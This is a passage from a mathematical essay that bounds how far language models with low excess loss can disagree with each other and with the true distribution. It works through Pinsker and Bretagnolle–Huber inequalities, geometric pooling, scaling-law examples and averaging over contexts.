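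"Rare" here refers to the total probability of the set A, not the probability of each token in it. Suppose 100 tokens each have true probability 0.01, and the model gives half of them 0.012 and the other half 0.008. Every token is rare, but merging each half into one outcome gives the fair coin example again, with a KL divergence of 0.0204, a TV of 0.1 and a bound of 0.101. Because a language model has a large vocabulary, small errors on many unlikely tokens could easily add up in this way.

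The refinement is more dependable when one token dominates. If the model gives its top token a probability of 0.9, then it gives every set of tokens a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, so none is near one half. Berend and colleagues found the tightest possible bound for this case. The smallest KL divergence that allows a TV of T is kl(0.9 − T, 0.9), for any T below 0.8. A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the TV to 0.045, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.071. The bound requires no knowledge of the true distribution beyond the divergence. An evaluator could apply it in every context where a model is confident, if the divergence in each context were known and not only the average.

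### When the divergence is large

TV is never more than 1, so Pinsker's inequality is useless once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. A single token with far too low a probability can cause this. If q1 lowered the probability of "sofa" to one in a million and gave the difference to "mat", its divergence from p would be 2.27 nats and Pinsker's bound would be 1.07.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality never runs out in this way:

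TV(p, q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(p||q))).

Its proof uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC = Σ √(p·q), which is 1 for equal distributions and 0 for distributions that share no token. The same coefficient, computed between two models, later gives a direct bound on their disagreement.

To connect BC with TV, compare the two probabilities of each token. The smaller ones add up to 1 − TV, the overlap. The larger ones add up to 1 + TV, because the two sums together must make 2. The product p·q is the smaller probability times the larger, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

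BC = Σ √(smaller × larger) ≤ √[(1 − TV)(1 + TV)] = √(1 − TV²).

To connect BC with KL, write BC as an average under p, namely Σ p·√(q/p). The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

ln BC ≥ Σ p · ½ ln(q/p) = −KL/2.

Squaring the two results and putting them together gives exp(−KL) ≤ BC² ≤ 1 − TV², which rearranges to the inequality.

The bound √(1 − exp(−KL)) is weaker than √(KL/2) for small divergences, because 1 − exp(−KL) is then close to KL, which makes the bound about √KL, or 1.41 times √(KL/2). The two bounds are equal when KL/2 = 1 − exp(−KL), at 1.594 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the threshold as 1.6.

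The table compares both with the best bound that is possible for arbitrary distributions, known as Vajda's bound. Berend and colleagues quote an exact formula for it. For each t > 0, there is a point on the curve with

TV = (t/2)[1 − (coth t − 1/t)²],

KL = ln(t/sinh t) + t coth t − (t/sinh t)².

| KL, nats | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
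| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 3 | none | 0.975 | 0.950 |

For KL divergences up to about half a nat, Pinsker's inequality is so close to the best possible bound that a more complicated formula is hardly worth using. A much tighter bound in that range has to use information about the particular distributions, as the refinement does.

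Some authors prefer a simpler form, TV ≤ 1 − ½ exp(−KL), which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) attributes to Tsybakov. It follows from the square-root form and is slightly weaker. Gerchinovitz and colleagues raised the factor from ½ to e^(−1/e), about 0.69. At 2 nats their version gives 0.906, which is tighter than the 0.930 in the table. It is loose for small divergences, allowing a TV of 0.31 even when the divergence is zero.

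### Why no reverse inequality holds

A small KL divergence guarantees a small TV, but the converse is false, because the KL divergence is infinite whenever the model assigns zero probability to a token that can occur. If that token has true probability 0.001 and the model scales up the others to compensate, the TV is only 0.001. The same construction gives an infinite KL divergence at any TV above zero.

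Language models normally turn their scores into probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero, so in principle the divergence is finite, but it can still be much larger than the TV. If the model gives the token a probability of e^−50, the divergence is 0.042, or 42 times the TV.

A reverse inequality needs a limit on how badly the model underrates things. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, identifies exactly what is required, using the squared Hellinger distance, h² = Σ (√p − √q)². In the notation used here, the result is

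KL(p||q) ≤ 3h² + R,

where R is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the tokens to which the model gives less than a quarter of their true probability. Kaji also proves that KL is at least R/3, so the extra term is unavoidable: if R is large compared with h², so is the divergence. The threshold of a quarter is a convenience, and a different one would only change the constants.

It is a short step from there to TV. For each token, (√p − √q)² is at most |p − q|, so h² is at most 2·TV, and

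KL(p||q) ≤ 6·TV + R.

The toy model q1 gives every token at least half its true probability, so R is zero. Its h² is 0.0217, which limits the divergence to at most 0.065, not far above the actual 0.047. The bound obtained through TV is much looser, at 0.6.

This failure doesn't affect the argument from low loss to agreement, which only needs an upper bound on TV in terms of KL. But it does mean that we can't infer a low loss from closeness in TV. If a new model's predictions are within 0.001 in TV of those of a model with an excellent loss, the new model's loss could still be much worse, because it may assign almost zero probability to a few tokens that do occur.

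### What the square root costs as models grow

Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages over contexts, by Jensen's inequality, so a model with excess loss ε has an average TV distance from the true distribution of at most √(ε/2). Halving this bound requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter of its value.

How much larger a model must be to halve the TV bound depends on how fast the excess loss falls with model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a power law to the Delphi family. With the floor at their best estimate, the excess loss is proportional to N^−0.313, where N is the number of parameters. Halving the excess therefore takes 2^(1/0.313), or about 9, times as many parameters. Halving the TV bound requires quartering the excess, which takes 4^(1/0.313), or about 84, times as many.

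The smallest Delphi model in the fit has 447 million parameters and an excess of about 1.71 nats per token. At that excess, Bretagnolle–Huber is the better inequality, and combined with Jensen's inequality it limits the average TV to 0.91. The largest model has 9.7 billion parameters and an excess of 0.63, which limits the average TV to 0.56. Increasing the model size nearly 22-fold therefore lowers the limit by less than two fifths. Halving the larger model's limit, to 0.28, would take a model with about 815 billion parameters, if the power law held that far. Its loss would be about 0.350 nats per byte, which is achievable, since Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base already have lower losses on the same text.

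Delphi is the cheapest case. The table applies the same arithmetic to other exponents from the same study, all fitted with the same floor.

| Family | Exponent | Size factor to halve the excess | Size factor to halve the TV bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 0.313 | 9 | 84 |
| Qwen3 | 0.247 | 17 | 270 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.222 | 23 | 520 |
| Pythia | 0.191 | 38 | 1,400 |

Part of the difference comes from the training data. Every Pythia model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so its exponent reflects size alone. Larger Delphi models trained on more text, from 1.22 billion tokens up to 160 billion, so the factor of 84 counts only the increase in parameters and leaves out the increase in text.

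The exponents also depend on the floor. Using only the smallest and largest Delphi models, the exponent is about 0.25 with the lowest floor in the sensitivity range and about 0.35 with the highest. The factor needed to halve the bound therefore ranges from about 50 to about 240.

These figures apply to the bound, and the actual TV may fall faster. If a larger model shrinks all its errors by the same proportion, the TV falls only as the square root of the excess loss, and 84 times the size is a fair estimate for Delphi. But a larger model might instead eliminate some errors, such as giving a rare token near-zero probability, and leave others unchanged. Eliminating an error removes its full contribution to both the KL divergence and the TV. If all the errors were similarly severe, the average TV would fall in proportion to the excess loss, and halving it would take about 9 times the size.

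## From two distances to the truth to one distance between the models

A model with a small excess loss is close to the true distribution, but we want to use two models' excess losses to bound the distance between them. The obvious way is to add their distances from the truth. Another is to compare both models with a pool of their predictions, which also shows how much of their error pooling would remove.

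Both methods work within one context, where a model's excess loss is its KL divergence from p. So ε1 here means KL(p||q1), and ε2 means KL(p||q2).

So far q2 has been exactly right in the toy context. Suppose now that it errs in the opposite direction from q1:

| Token | True distribution p | Model q1 | Model q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| floor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

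Then ε1 is 0.047 nats, ε2 is 0.030, and the TV between the models is 0.2.

### Adding the distances

For any token y, the gap between the two models is at most the sum of their gaps from the truth:

|q1(y) − q2(y)| ≤ |q1(y) − p(y)| + |p(y) − q2(y)|.

Adding this up over all tokens and halving gives the triangle inequality, TV(q1, q2) ≤ TV(q1, p) + TV(p, q2). Pinsker's inequality limits each term on the right, so

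TV(q1, q2) ≤ √(ε1/2) + √(ε2/2).

We can call this the triangle bound. In the toy context it is about 0.28, compared with an actual TV of 0.2. The gap comes entirely from Pinsker's inequality. The triangle inequality is an equality here, because each model is at a TV of 0.1 from p and their errors point in opposite directions.

The triangle bound does not depend on whether the models make the same errors. If q2 were a copy of q1, the TV between them would be zero, but the bound would still be 0.31.

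### Why KL divergences do not add up this way

The argument uses TV because no multiple of ε1 + ε2 limits KL(q1||q2) in general. Suppose the tokens "of" and "and" never follow "The cat sat on the". Model q1 gives "of" a probability of 0.001 and "and" a probability of zero, while q2 does the reverse. Both models scale the true probabilities of all other tokens by 0.999. Each model then has an excess loss of only about 0.001 nats, and the TV between them is only 0.001. But KL(q1||q2) is infinite because q2 gives zero probability to "of", which has positive probability under q1. KL(q2||q1) is likewise infinite because of "and".

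Replacing the zeros with tiny probabilities makes the divergence finite, but low loss still doesn't bound it. When those probabilities are e^−50, KL(q1||q2) is about 0.043, or 43 times either model's excess loss, and it grows without limit as they shrink.

KL divergence can violate the triangle inequality even when no probability is extreme, because for small differences it behaves like a squared distance. If a coin is fair and two models assign heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each model has an excess loss of 0.0204, but the KL divergence between them is 0.0811, about twice the sum of their excess losses.

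### The geometric pool

The other method starts by averaging the two models' log-probabilities. For each token, this gives the logarithm of √(q1(y)·q2(y)). These square roots add up to the two models' Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC, so we divide by it to get a proper distribution:

r(y) = √(q1(y)·q2(y)) / BC.

This is the geometric pool. In the toy context the square roots are 0.490, 0.300 and 0.173, so BC is 0.963 and r gives the three tokens probabilities 0.509, 0.311 and 0.180. They are much closer to p than either model's probabilities, because the two models' errors largely cancel.

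Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

−½ ln q1(y) − ½ ln q2(y) = −ln r(y) − ln BC.

The left side is the average of the two models' losses when token y comes next, and −ln r(y) is the pool's loss. So the pool's loss is below the models' average by −ln BC, here 0.038 nats, no matter which token comes. Now add ln p(y) to both sides, average over p and double the result:

KL(p||q1) + KL(p||q2) = 2 KL(p||r) − 2 ln BC.

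The total excess loss of the two models is the error they share plus the disagreement between them. The disagreement term, −2 ln BC, depends only on the two models, not on p. In the toy context, the total excess loss is 0.078, with 0.003 from shared error and 0.075 from disagreement, so disagreement accounts for about 96% of it. If q2 were a copy of q1, BC would be 1 and the total excess loss would be 0.095, all of it shared error.

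"Shared error" here means the error that remains after pooling, which is not always an error that both models make. Suppose again that q2 is exactly right, so only q1 has excess loss. The disagreement term is then 0.022, and the remaining 0.026 counts as shared even though q2 has no error, because an equal pool of q1 and q2 still has some of q1's error.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same split, averaged over contexts. They call the disagreement the visible part of the excess loss, since anyone with the models can measure it. The pool's excess is the invisible part, which can't be measured without knowing the loss floor. Two models can agree almost perfectly while both are far from the truth.

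### Why the pool averages logarithms

We could also pool the models by averaging their probabilities. In the toy context this arithmetic pool happens to equal p, so it is better than the geometric pool. But its advantage over the models' average loss varies by token. It is 0.020 nats for "mat", zero for "floor" and 0.144 for "sofa". We need p to average these figures, so they don't give us a measure of disagreement that is independent of p. The geometric pool's advantage is 0.038 nats for every token.

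*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, a 2017 paper on combining expert opinions, pairs squared distance with averaged probabilities and KL divergence with geometric pooling.

The identity is much older than language models. *Selecting Weighting Factors in Logarithmic Opinion Pools* (Heskes, 1997) used it to choose each pool member's weight, with classifiers trained on cross-entropy as one example. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (Vecer, 2026) states it for any number of models with any weights and calls it classical.

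These authors treated disagreement as a benefit because they wanted a better pool. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) defines the diversity of a group of models as their average loss minus the group's loss. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) writes the same quantity as the average KL divergence from the pool to its members. We can check this by setting p = r in the identity, which removes the shared error and leaves −ln BC = ½ KL(r||q1) + ½ KL(r||q2).

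### The direct bound

The shared error can't be negative, so the identity immediately gives

−2 ln BC ≤ ε1 + ε2.

The left side is the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 between q1 and q2. Rényi divergences are a family with one member for each positive order α. For orders other than 1, the formula is

D_α(q1||q2) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ q1(y)^α · q2(y)^(1−α),

and the divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1. Order 1/2 is the only one that is the same in both directions, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, point out.

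They also prove a more general theorem, which at order 1/2 becomes

D_{1/2}(q1, q2) = the minimum of KL(R||q1) + KL(R||q2) over all distributions R.

If R is the unknown truth, the right side is the smallest total excess loss that q1 and q2 could have. The minimum occurs when the truth is the geometric pool of q1 and q2. Two models that disagree by 0.075 nats therefore have a total excess loss of at least 0.075 nats, whatever the text is like. Van Erven and Harremoës credit Csiszár with an earlier use of the identity behind the theorem, and Shayevitz with a proof for finite sets of outcomes.

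*A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences* (Anantharam, 2017) extends the theorem to negative orders and proves the case needed here in one step. The average of ε1 and ε2 equals the average under p of −ln[√(q1·q2)/p]. Because −ln is convex, this is at least −ln Σ √(q1·q2), which is −ln BC. The proof is shorter than the one through the pool, but it doesn't identify the shared error that the inequality leaves out. Anantharam also scales the divergence differently, so his figure at order 1/2 is twice the other paper's.

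It remains to get from BC to TV. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument in the proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality showed that BC ≤ √(1 − TV²) for any two distributions. Applying it to q1 and q2 gives

TV(q1, q2) ≤ √(1 − BC²) ≤ √(1 − exp(−(ε1 + ε2))).

This is the direct bound. In the toy context it is 0.274, slightly below the triangle bound of 0.278. Knowing BC itself would lower it to 0.269, and this difference, which is small here, is the effect of the shared error. If q2 is exactly right, the direct bound reduces to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

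Like KL, the Rényi divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so we cannot bound the divergence between two distributions by adding their divergences from a third. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example in which one coin always lands tails, one is fair and one always lands heads. The fair coin has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693, from each of the others, but the divergence between those two is infinite, so even the square roots of the divergences violate the triangle inequality. This causes no difficulty with three or more language models, because we can apply the direct bound to each pair. If every model in a group has an excess loss of at most ε, any two are within √(1 − exp(−2ε)) of each other, however large the group is.

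### A pair of models that reaches the bound

Take two equally likely tokens, so that p = (1/2, 1/2). Let q1 = (1/2 + δ, 1/2 − δ), and let q2 be its mirror image, (1/2 − δ, 1/2 + δ). The TV between the models is 2δ. Each excess loss is

½ ln[(1/2)/(1/2 + δ)] + ½ ln[(1/2)/(1/2 − δ)] = −½ ln(1 − 4δ²),

so ε1 + ε2 = −ln(1 − 4δ²). Substituting this into the direct bound gives √(1 − (1 − 4δ²)) = 2δ, exactly the TV.

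The example works for every δ from 0 to 1/2, so the direct bound can be exact at every TV below 1. No formula that uses only the sum of the excess losses can improve on it. The two models in the example have equal losses, so when the losses are equal, no formula that uses them separately can improve on it either.

The mirror pair reaches the bound because both steps hold with equality. The pool of q1 and q2 is (1/2, 1/2), which is p, so the models share no error. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact because the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller one is the same for both tokens.

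Both conditions can also hold for a large vocabulary. In the earlier example of 100 equally likely tokens, one model gave probability 0.012 to half of them and 0.008 to the rest. If a second model swaps these two probabilities, the TV between the models is 0.2 and their total excess loss is 0.0408, both the same as for the mirror pair with δ = 0.1.

Real models are unlikely to reach the bound. Similar networks trained on similar text will probably make many of the same errors, and any shared error makes the direct bound looser. But the loss figures don't measure how much error two models share, so a guarantee based only on those figures must hold even if they share none.

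### Which bound is smaller

The triangle bound can be smaller than the direct bound when one model is much better than the other. The table compares the two bounds for several pairs of excess losses, in nats.

| ε1 | ε2 | Triangle bound | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.426 |
| 0.63 | 0.63 | none | 0.846 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.294 | 0.323 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
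| 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.688 |

If both excess losses equal ε, the triangle bound is √(2ε) and the direct bound is √(1 − exp(−2ε)). The direct bound is never larger, because 1 − exp(−x) is at most x. The difference is negligible for small ε but important for large ε, since the triangle bound reaches 1, the maximum possible TV, at half a nat. The best estimate of the largest Delphi model's excess loss is 0.63 nats per token. If two models each had that excess loss in some context, the triangle bound would not limit their disagreement there, while the direct bound would limit it to a TV of 0.85.

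If ε2 is zero, the triangle bound is Pinsker's inequality for q1 and the direct bound is Bretagnolle–Huber, which is weaker for small divergences. The direct bound uses only the total excess loss, so it must cover the worst case, in which both models contribute equally. When both excess losses are small, the triangle bound is smaller if √ε1 and √ε2 differ by more than about ε1 + ε2. At a total of 0.02 nats, a split of 0.012 and 0.008 is enough. Both bounds always hold, so one can use the smaller.

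The triangle bound can also come from a pool, if the pool is allowed unequal weights. Let q1 have weight w and q2 weight 1 − w. Van Erven and Harremoës give a version of Pinsker's inequality for Rényi divergences of order up to 1, which they credit to Gilardoni. Combined with their theorem about the minimum, it gives

TV² ≤ ε1/[2(1 − w)] + ε2/(2w).

The best choice is w = √ε2/(√ε1 + √ε2), which gives more weight to the better model. Substituting it gives (√(ε1/2) + √(ε2/2))², the square of the triangle bound. So the triangle bound adapts the weights to the models, while the direct bound fixes them at one half but uses a sharper inequality between the Rényi divergence and TV.

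### Replacing the floor with the pool's loss

Both bounds need the excess losses and therefore the unknown floor. The pool offers a way around this. Let L1, L2 and Lr be the cross-entropies of q1, q2 and their pool under p. Each is the entropy of p plus a KL divergence, so when we rewrite the identity in terms of losses, the entropy cancels:

−2 ln BC = L1 + L2 − 2·Lr.

So the disagreement is twice the difference between the models' average loss and the pool's loss. In the toy context, the average loss is 1.069 nats and the pool's is 1.031, a difference of 0.038.

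Measuring Lr requires both models' full distributions, and anyone who has those can compute the TV directly. The formula is more useful for predicting disagreement between models that nobody has compared. Suppose the pool belongs to some class of predictors, and none of them has a loss below L*. Then Lr is at least L*, and

TV(q1, q2) ≤ √(1 − exp(−(L1 + L2 − 2L*))).

Two models therefore disagree little if no predictor in a class containing their pool does much better than they do, even if their losses are well above the floor. If the class contains every possible predictor, L* is the entropy of p and the result reduces to the direct bound. With a smaller class, L* can be higher and the bound tighter.

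### Anchoring on the midpoint

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, develop this idea for models that predict a number, such as a price, and whose loss is the squared error. They measure the disagreement D between two models, f1 and f2, by the average squared difference between their predictions. With f̄ for the average of the two predictions and MSE for mean squared error, they show that

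D(f1, f2) = 2 × [MSE(f1) + MSE(f2) − 2·MSE(f̄)].

Let a and b be the two models' errors on one example. The midpoint of their predictions has error (a + b)/2, and a² + b² − 2[(a + b)/2]² equals (a − b)²/2. Doubling both sides and averaging over examples gives the identity. For example, if the true value is 10 and the models predict 11 and 13, their squared errors are 1 and 9, and the midpoint's is 4. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 9 − 2 × 4) = 4, the squared difference between 11 and 13.

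This is the two-model case of a result that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes that Wood and colleagues later generalised it to a family of losses that includes log loss. Researchers normally use such results to show that averaging models reduces error. Eaton and colleagues instead use theirs to bound how much two models disagree, given their errors, so only the proof needs the averaged model.

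If the midpoint belongs to a class of predictors whose lowest possible error is R, then D is at most 2(MSE(f1) − R) + 2(MSE(f2) − R). The average of two neural networks with n internal units each is a network with 2n units, because one can run both side by side and average their outputs. Let R_n be the lowest error that any network with n units can reach. If both models are within η of R_n, then

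D(f1, f2) ≤ 4(R_n − R_2n + η).

If doubling a network's size would barely reduce the error, two nearly optimal networks of the original size must nearly agree. The same argument works for regression trees, which predict from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Attaching a copy of one tree to every leaf of the other gives a tree of twice the depth that can compute the average of the two trees' predictions.

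Models can satisfy this condition while being very inaccurate. Eaton and colleagues give an example using stacking, in which a developer trains k base models and then fits a linear combination of them. Suppose almost every base model is uninformative, but a very rare one is perfect. Stacked models stay inaccurate until k is large enough to include the rare one. Doubling a small k brings almost no improvement, so two independent developers would get inaccurate models that agree closely. A bound that started from the floor would be useless here.

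The error cannot go below zero, so it must level off as the size n grows. If errors lie between 0 and 1, doubling the size reduces the error by at most α for some n no larger than 2^(1/α). This bound on n is 1,024 for α = 0.1, but 2^100 for α = 0.01, which is far larger than any network. In practice, the power laws that researchers fit to losses are more informative. If the excess loss falls as n^−γ, the reduction from doubling also falls as n^−γ.

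Eaton and colleagues also show that the factor of 4 is the best possible for stacking. In their construction, each base model is the target plus its own independent noise of variance σ². When all the base models are distinct, the ratio of disagreement to the gain from doubling is 4 − 2σ²/(k + σ²). With one base model (k = 1) and σ² = 0.1, the ratio is 3.82, and it approaches 4 as the noise shrinks. They prove this only for stacking, so the factor could conceivably be smaller for neural networks.

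### Why the extension does not cover cross-entropy

Eaton and colleagues extend their results to predictions with several components and to any strongly convex loss. A loss is strongly convex if, for some fixed μ > 0, its graph lies above each of its tangent planes by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The bound for neural networks becomes

D(f1, f2) ≤ (8/μ)(R_n − R_2n + η).

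Squared error has μ = 2, which recovers the factor of 4. They describe the extension as covering models that output distributions, but they do not discuss cross-entropy, which does not meet their definition.

Suppose first that a prediction is a list of logits. Adding 1 to every logit changes the list but not the probabilities, so the loss is flat in that direction and no positive μ works. Requiring the logits to add up to zero would remove this direction, but the loss also flattens as the model becomes confident. With two tokens, the curvature in the difference between their logits is q(1 − q), which is about 0.001 when the model gives one token a probability of 0.999.

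When a prediction is a list of probabilities, the loss is −ln q(y), where y is the actual next token. It does not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability. If "mat" comes next, the predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) both have a loss of 0.693. The tangent plane at either prediction also has the same height at both, so the loss does not rise above it, whereas strong convexity requires a rise of at least 0.01μ. The loss is strongly convex only when there are two tokens, because one probability then determines the other. Averaging over the possible next tokens restores some curvature, but the guaranteed amount depends on the probability of the rarest tokens. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, that probability is close to zero, which makes the bound useless.

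The geometric pool avoids this problem because its identity is exact and needs no μ. The argument about doubling then carries over to language models with little change. To pool two networks geometrically, one runs them side by side, averages their logits and converts the result into probabilities. If a class of networks of twice the size allows this, and each model's loss is within η of R_n, now the lowest cross-entropy for size n, then

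average of −2 ln BC ≤ 2(R_n − R_2n + η),

where the average is over contexts.

The Delphi family illustrates the size of this limit. With the exponent of 0.313 that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of parameters removes 1 − 2^−0.313, or about 19.5%, of the excess loss. For the largest model, this reduction is about 0.12 nats per token, so the average disagreement would be at most about 0.25 nats. In a context with exactly that much disagreement, the TV could be up to 0.47, compared with 0.85 from the full excess losses.

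This estimate also depends much less on the floor. Over the range of plausible floors, the model's excess loss varies from 0.55 to 0.92 nats, but the gain from doubling varies only from about 0.12 to 0.15. The gain is a difference between two losses, so the floor affects it only through the shape of the fitted curve.

It is not a guarantee, however, because R_2n is the lowest loss that any network of twice the size could have, whereas the fitted curve describes the losses that Delphi's developers reached, with more training text for the larger models.

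### Why a better model's loss is not a valid floor

Using the best available model's loss as L* is valid only if the pool of q1 and q2 has no lower loss than that model. If the pool's loss is lower, the calculation understates the disagreement and the resulting bound can be false.

The mirror pair with δ = 0.1 shows this. The two models assign probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 to heads on a fair coin, and each has an excess loss of 0.0204. A third model assigns 0.55 and is clearly better than both, with an excess loss of 0.0050. Using its loss as L* gives L1 + L2 − 2L* = 0.0308 and a TV bound of 0.174, but the actual TV is 0.2. The calculation fails because the pool of the two models matches the coin's probabilities exactly, so its loss is lower than the third model's.

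Something similar can happen with trained models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three language models with single larger models that had the same total number of parameters or used the same training compute. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, but on specialised text, such as music notation and records of chess games, some had a lower loss.

They expect such cases to become more common as models grow. In their fits, the benefit of pooling shrinks more slowly with size than the benefit of using a larger model. If those trends continue, an ensemble will have a lower loss than a single model of the same total size beyond some size. Using a larger model's loss in place of the pool's is therefore riskier for large models than for small ones.

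## What averaging over contexts does to the bound

The direct bound limits the TV between two models in one context, given their excess losses there. But a loss figure is an average over many contexts, so from here on ε1 and ε2 are again averages over the whole text. Let s be the two models' combined excess loss in one context, so the average of s is ε1 + ε2.

In each context, TV is at most √(1 − exp(−s)). Replacing s with its average over contexts gives a valid upper bound on the average TV, because the result may be higher than the average of the per-context bounds but is never lower.

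### Concavity and Jensen's inequality

Plotted against s, the largest TV the bound allows starts at zero, climbs steeply, then flattens as it approaches 1. It flattens because 1 − exp(−s) does so as s grows, and taking the square root flattens it further. The curve is therefore concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it lies below the curve.

Suppose two contexts are equally common, one with s = 0 and the other with s = 0.2. Their bounds are 0 and 0.426, which average 0.213. At the average s of 0.1, the bound is 0.308. The curve is concave, so the midpoint of the straight line joining the two points, 0.213, lies below it.

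Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of contexts with any weights: the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. (Ivora (2022), in *Relations Between Probability Measures*, gives the version for convex functions, where the inequality is reversed.) To prove it, draw the tangent to the curve at the average value of s. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the bound in each context is at most the tangent's height there. The tangent is straight, so its average height is its height at the average of s, which is where it touches the curve. Hence

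average TV ≤ average of √(1 − exp(−s)) ≤ √(1 − exp(−(ε1 + ε2))).

The triangle bound also holds after averaging over contexts, because √(ε1/2) and √(ε2/2) are both concave. All the averages must use the same contexts with the same weights, so both losses must be measured on the same text.

The limits calculated earlier for a single context therefore also hold for averages over contexts. These include the limit of 0.85 for two models with the largest Delphi model's excess loss, and the estimate of 0.47 based on doubling that model's size.

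*TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, compares two versions of one model in the same way, applying Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and then Jensen's to the average over prompts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) averages over positions in a text of n tokens. A test that reads k tokens at some position to distinguish the true distribution from the model's has an advantage of at most √(k·KL/(2n)), where KL is the divergence for the whole text. Since KL/n is the average divergence per token, the bound for k = 1 is Pinsker's inequality applied to averages. A window of k tokens raises that bound by a factor of √k.

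The direct bound extends to passages in a similar way. Excess losses add up along a passage, so if two models each continue the same real text for k tokens, the average TV between their continuations is at most √(1 − exp(−k(ε1 + ε2))). With a combined excess of 0.1 nats per token, the bound is 0.31 for one token and 0.80 for ten. It covers text that the models write themselves, but it soon gets too close to 1 to be of much use.

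### The same loss, spread out or concentrated

How much disagreement a given loss allows depends on how the excess is spread across contexts. The table covers cases where the combined excess averages 0.1 nats over all contexts, is equal within some share of them, and is zero in the rest.

| Share of contexts with any excess | Combined excess in each, nats | Largest TV in each | Largest average TV |
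|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99998 | 0.01 |

Jensen's inequality holds with equality only in the first row, where s is the same in every context. Two models that were a mirror pair in every context would reach that row's limit, so no formula that uses only the sum of the average excess losses can improve on it.

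In the last row, the limit from the average loss is about 31 times too high. An excess of 10 nats is large for one context, but it could arise if two tokens were equally likely and each model gave a probability of about 0.99999 to a different one.

The average TV decreases down the table because a small excess in a context allows more TV per nat than a large one. An excess of 0.1 nats allows a TV of 0.31, or 3.1 per nat, whereas 10 nats allow only 0.1 per nat. TV can't exceed 1, so once two models disagree almost completely in a context, any further loss there adds almost nothing to their disagreement.

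The same loss is therefore compatible with either mild disagreement in every context or near-total disagreement in one context out of a hundred. The average TV can't always distinguish these cases either. An average of 0.01 could mean a gap of one percentage point in every context, or no gap in 99% of contexts and completely different predictions in the other 1%.

### How uneven the excess is likely to be

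The excess loss of real models is probably spread very unevenly across contexts. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a typical token stayed roughly level, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. These drops happened at different times for different tokens. So at any moment, much of the loss that further training will remove comes from tokens the model has yet to learn. Some tokens never become predictable, and their loss may be part of the floor.

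Wang and colleagues also compared three runs with different random seeds, and the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in each. Two similarly trained models would then have much of their excess in the same contexts. If they also make similar errors in those contexts, which seems likely when neither has learned the pattern, they disagree less than even a context-by-context bound allows.

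The divergence between two models also varies from context to context. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between small models that differed only in their seeds. They warn that the average can hide this variation, so they also averaged separately over kinds of token. By the end of training, the models agreed more closely on frequent tokens and on function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than on rare tokens and content words. In their examples of individual tokens, the largest divergence is more than 200 times the smallest.

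*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a more extreme case, comparing a model with versions of itself after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, changed the predictions at many more positions. There is less reason to expect such similarity between two models trained separately from scratch, so these percentages don't carry over to them.

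Disagreement may also become more concentrated as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used another model's entropy to sort contexts into six fixed groups, from easy to hard, and measured disagreement between Pythia models with different seeds. Disagreement fell with model size in every group, but faster in the easy ones, so the hard contexts made up a growing share of the total. If excess loss follows the same pattern, the bound calculated from average loss gets looser with scale.

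### Bounding one group of contexts at a time

We can get a tighter bound if we know roughly how the excess is spread across contexts. To do this, we divide the contexts into groups, apply the averaged bound within each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the text. By Jensen's inequality, the result is never higher than the bound from the overall mean.

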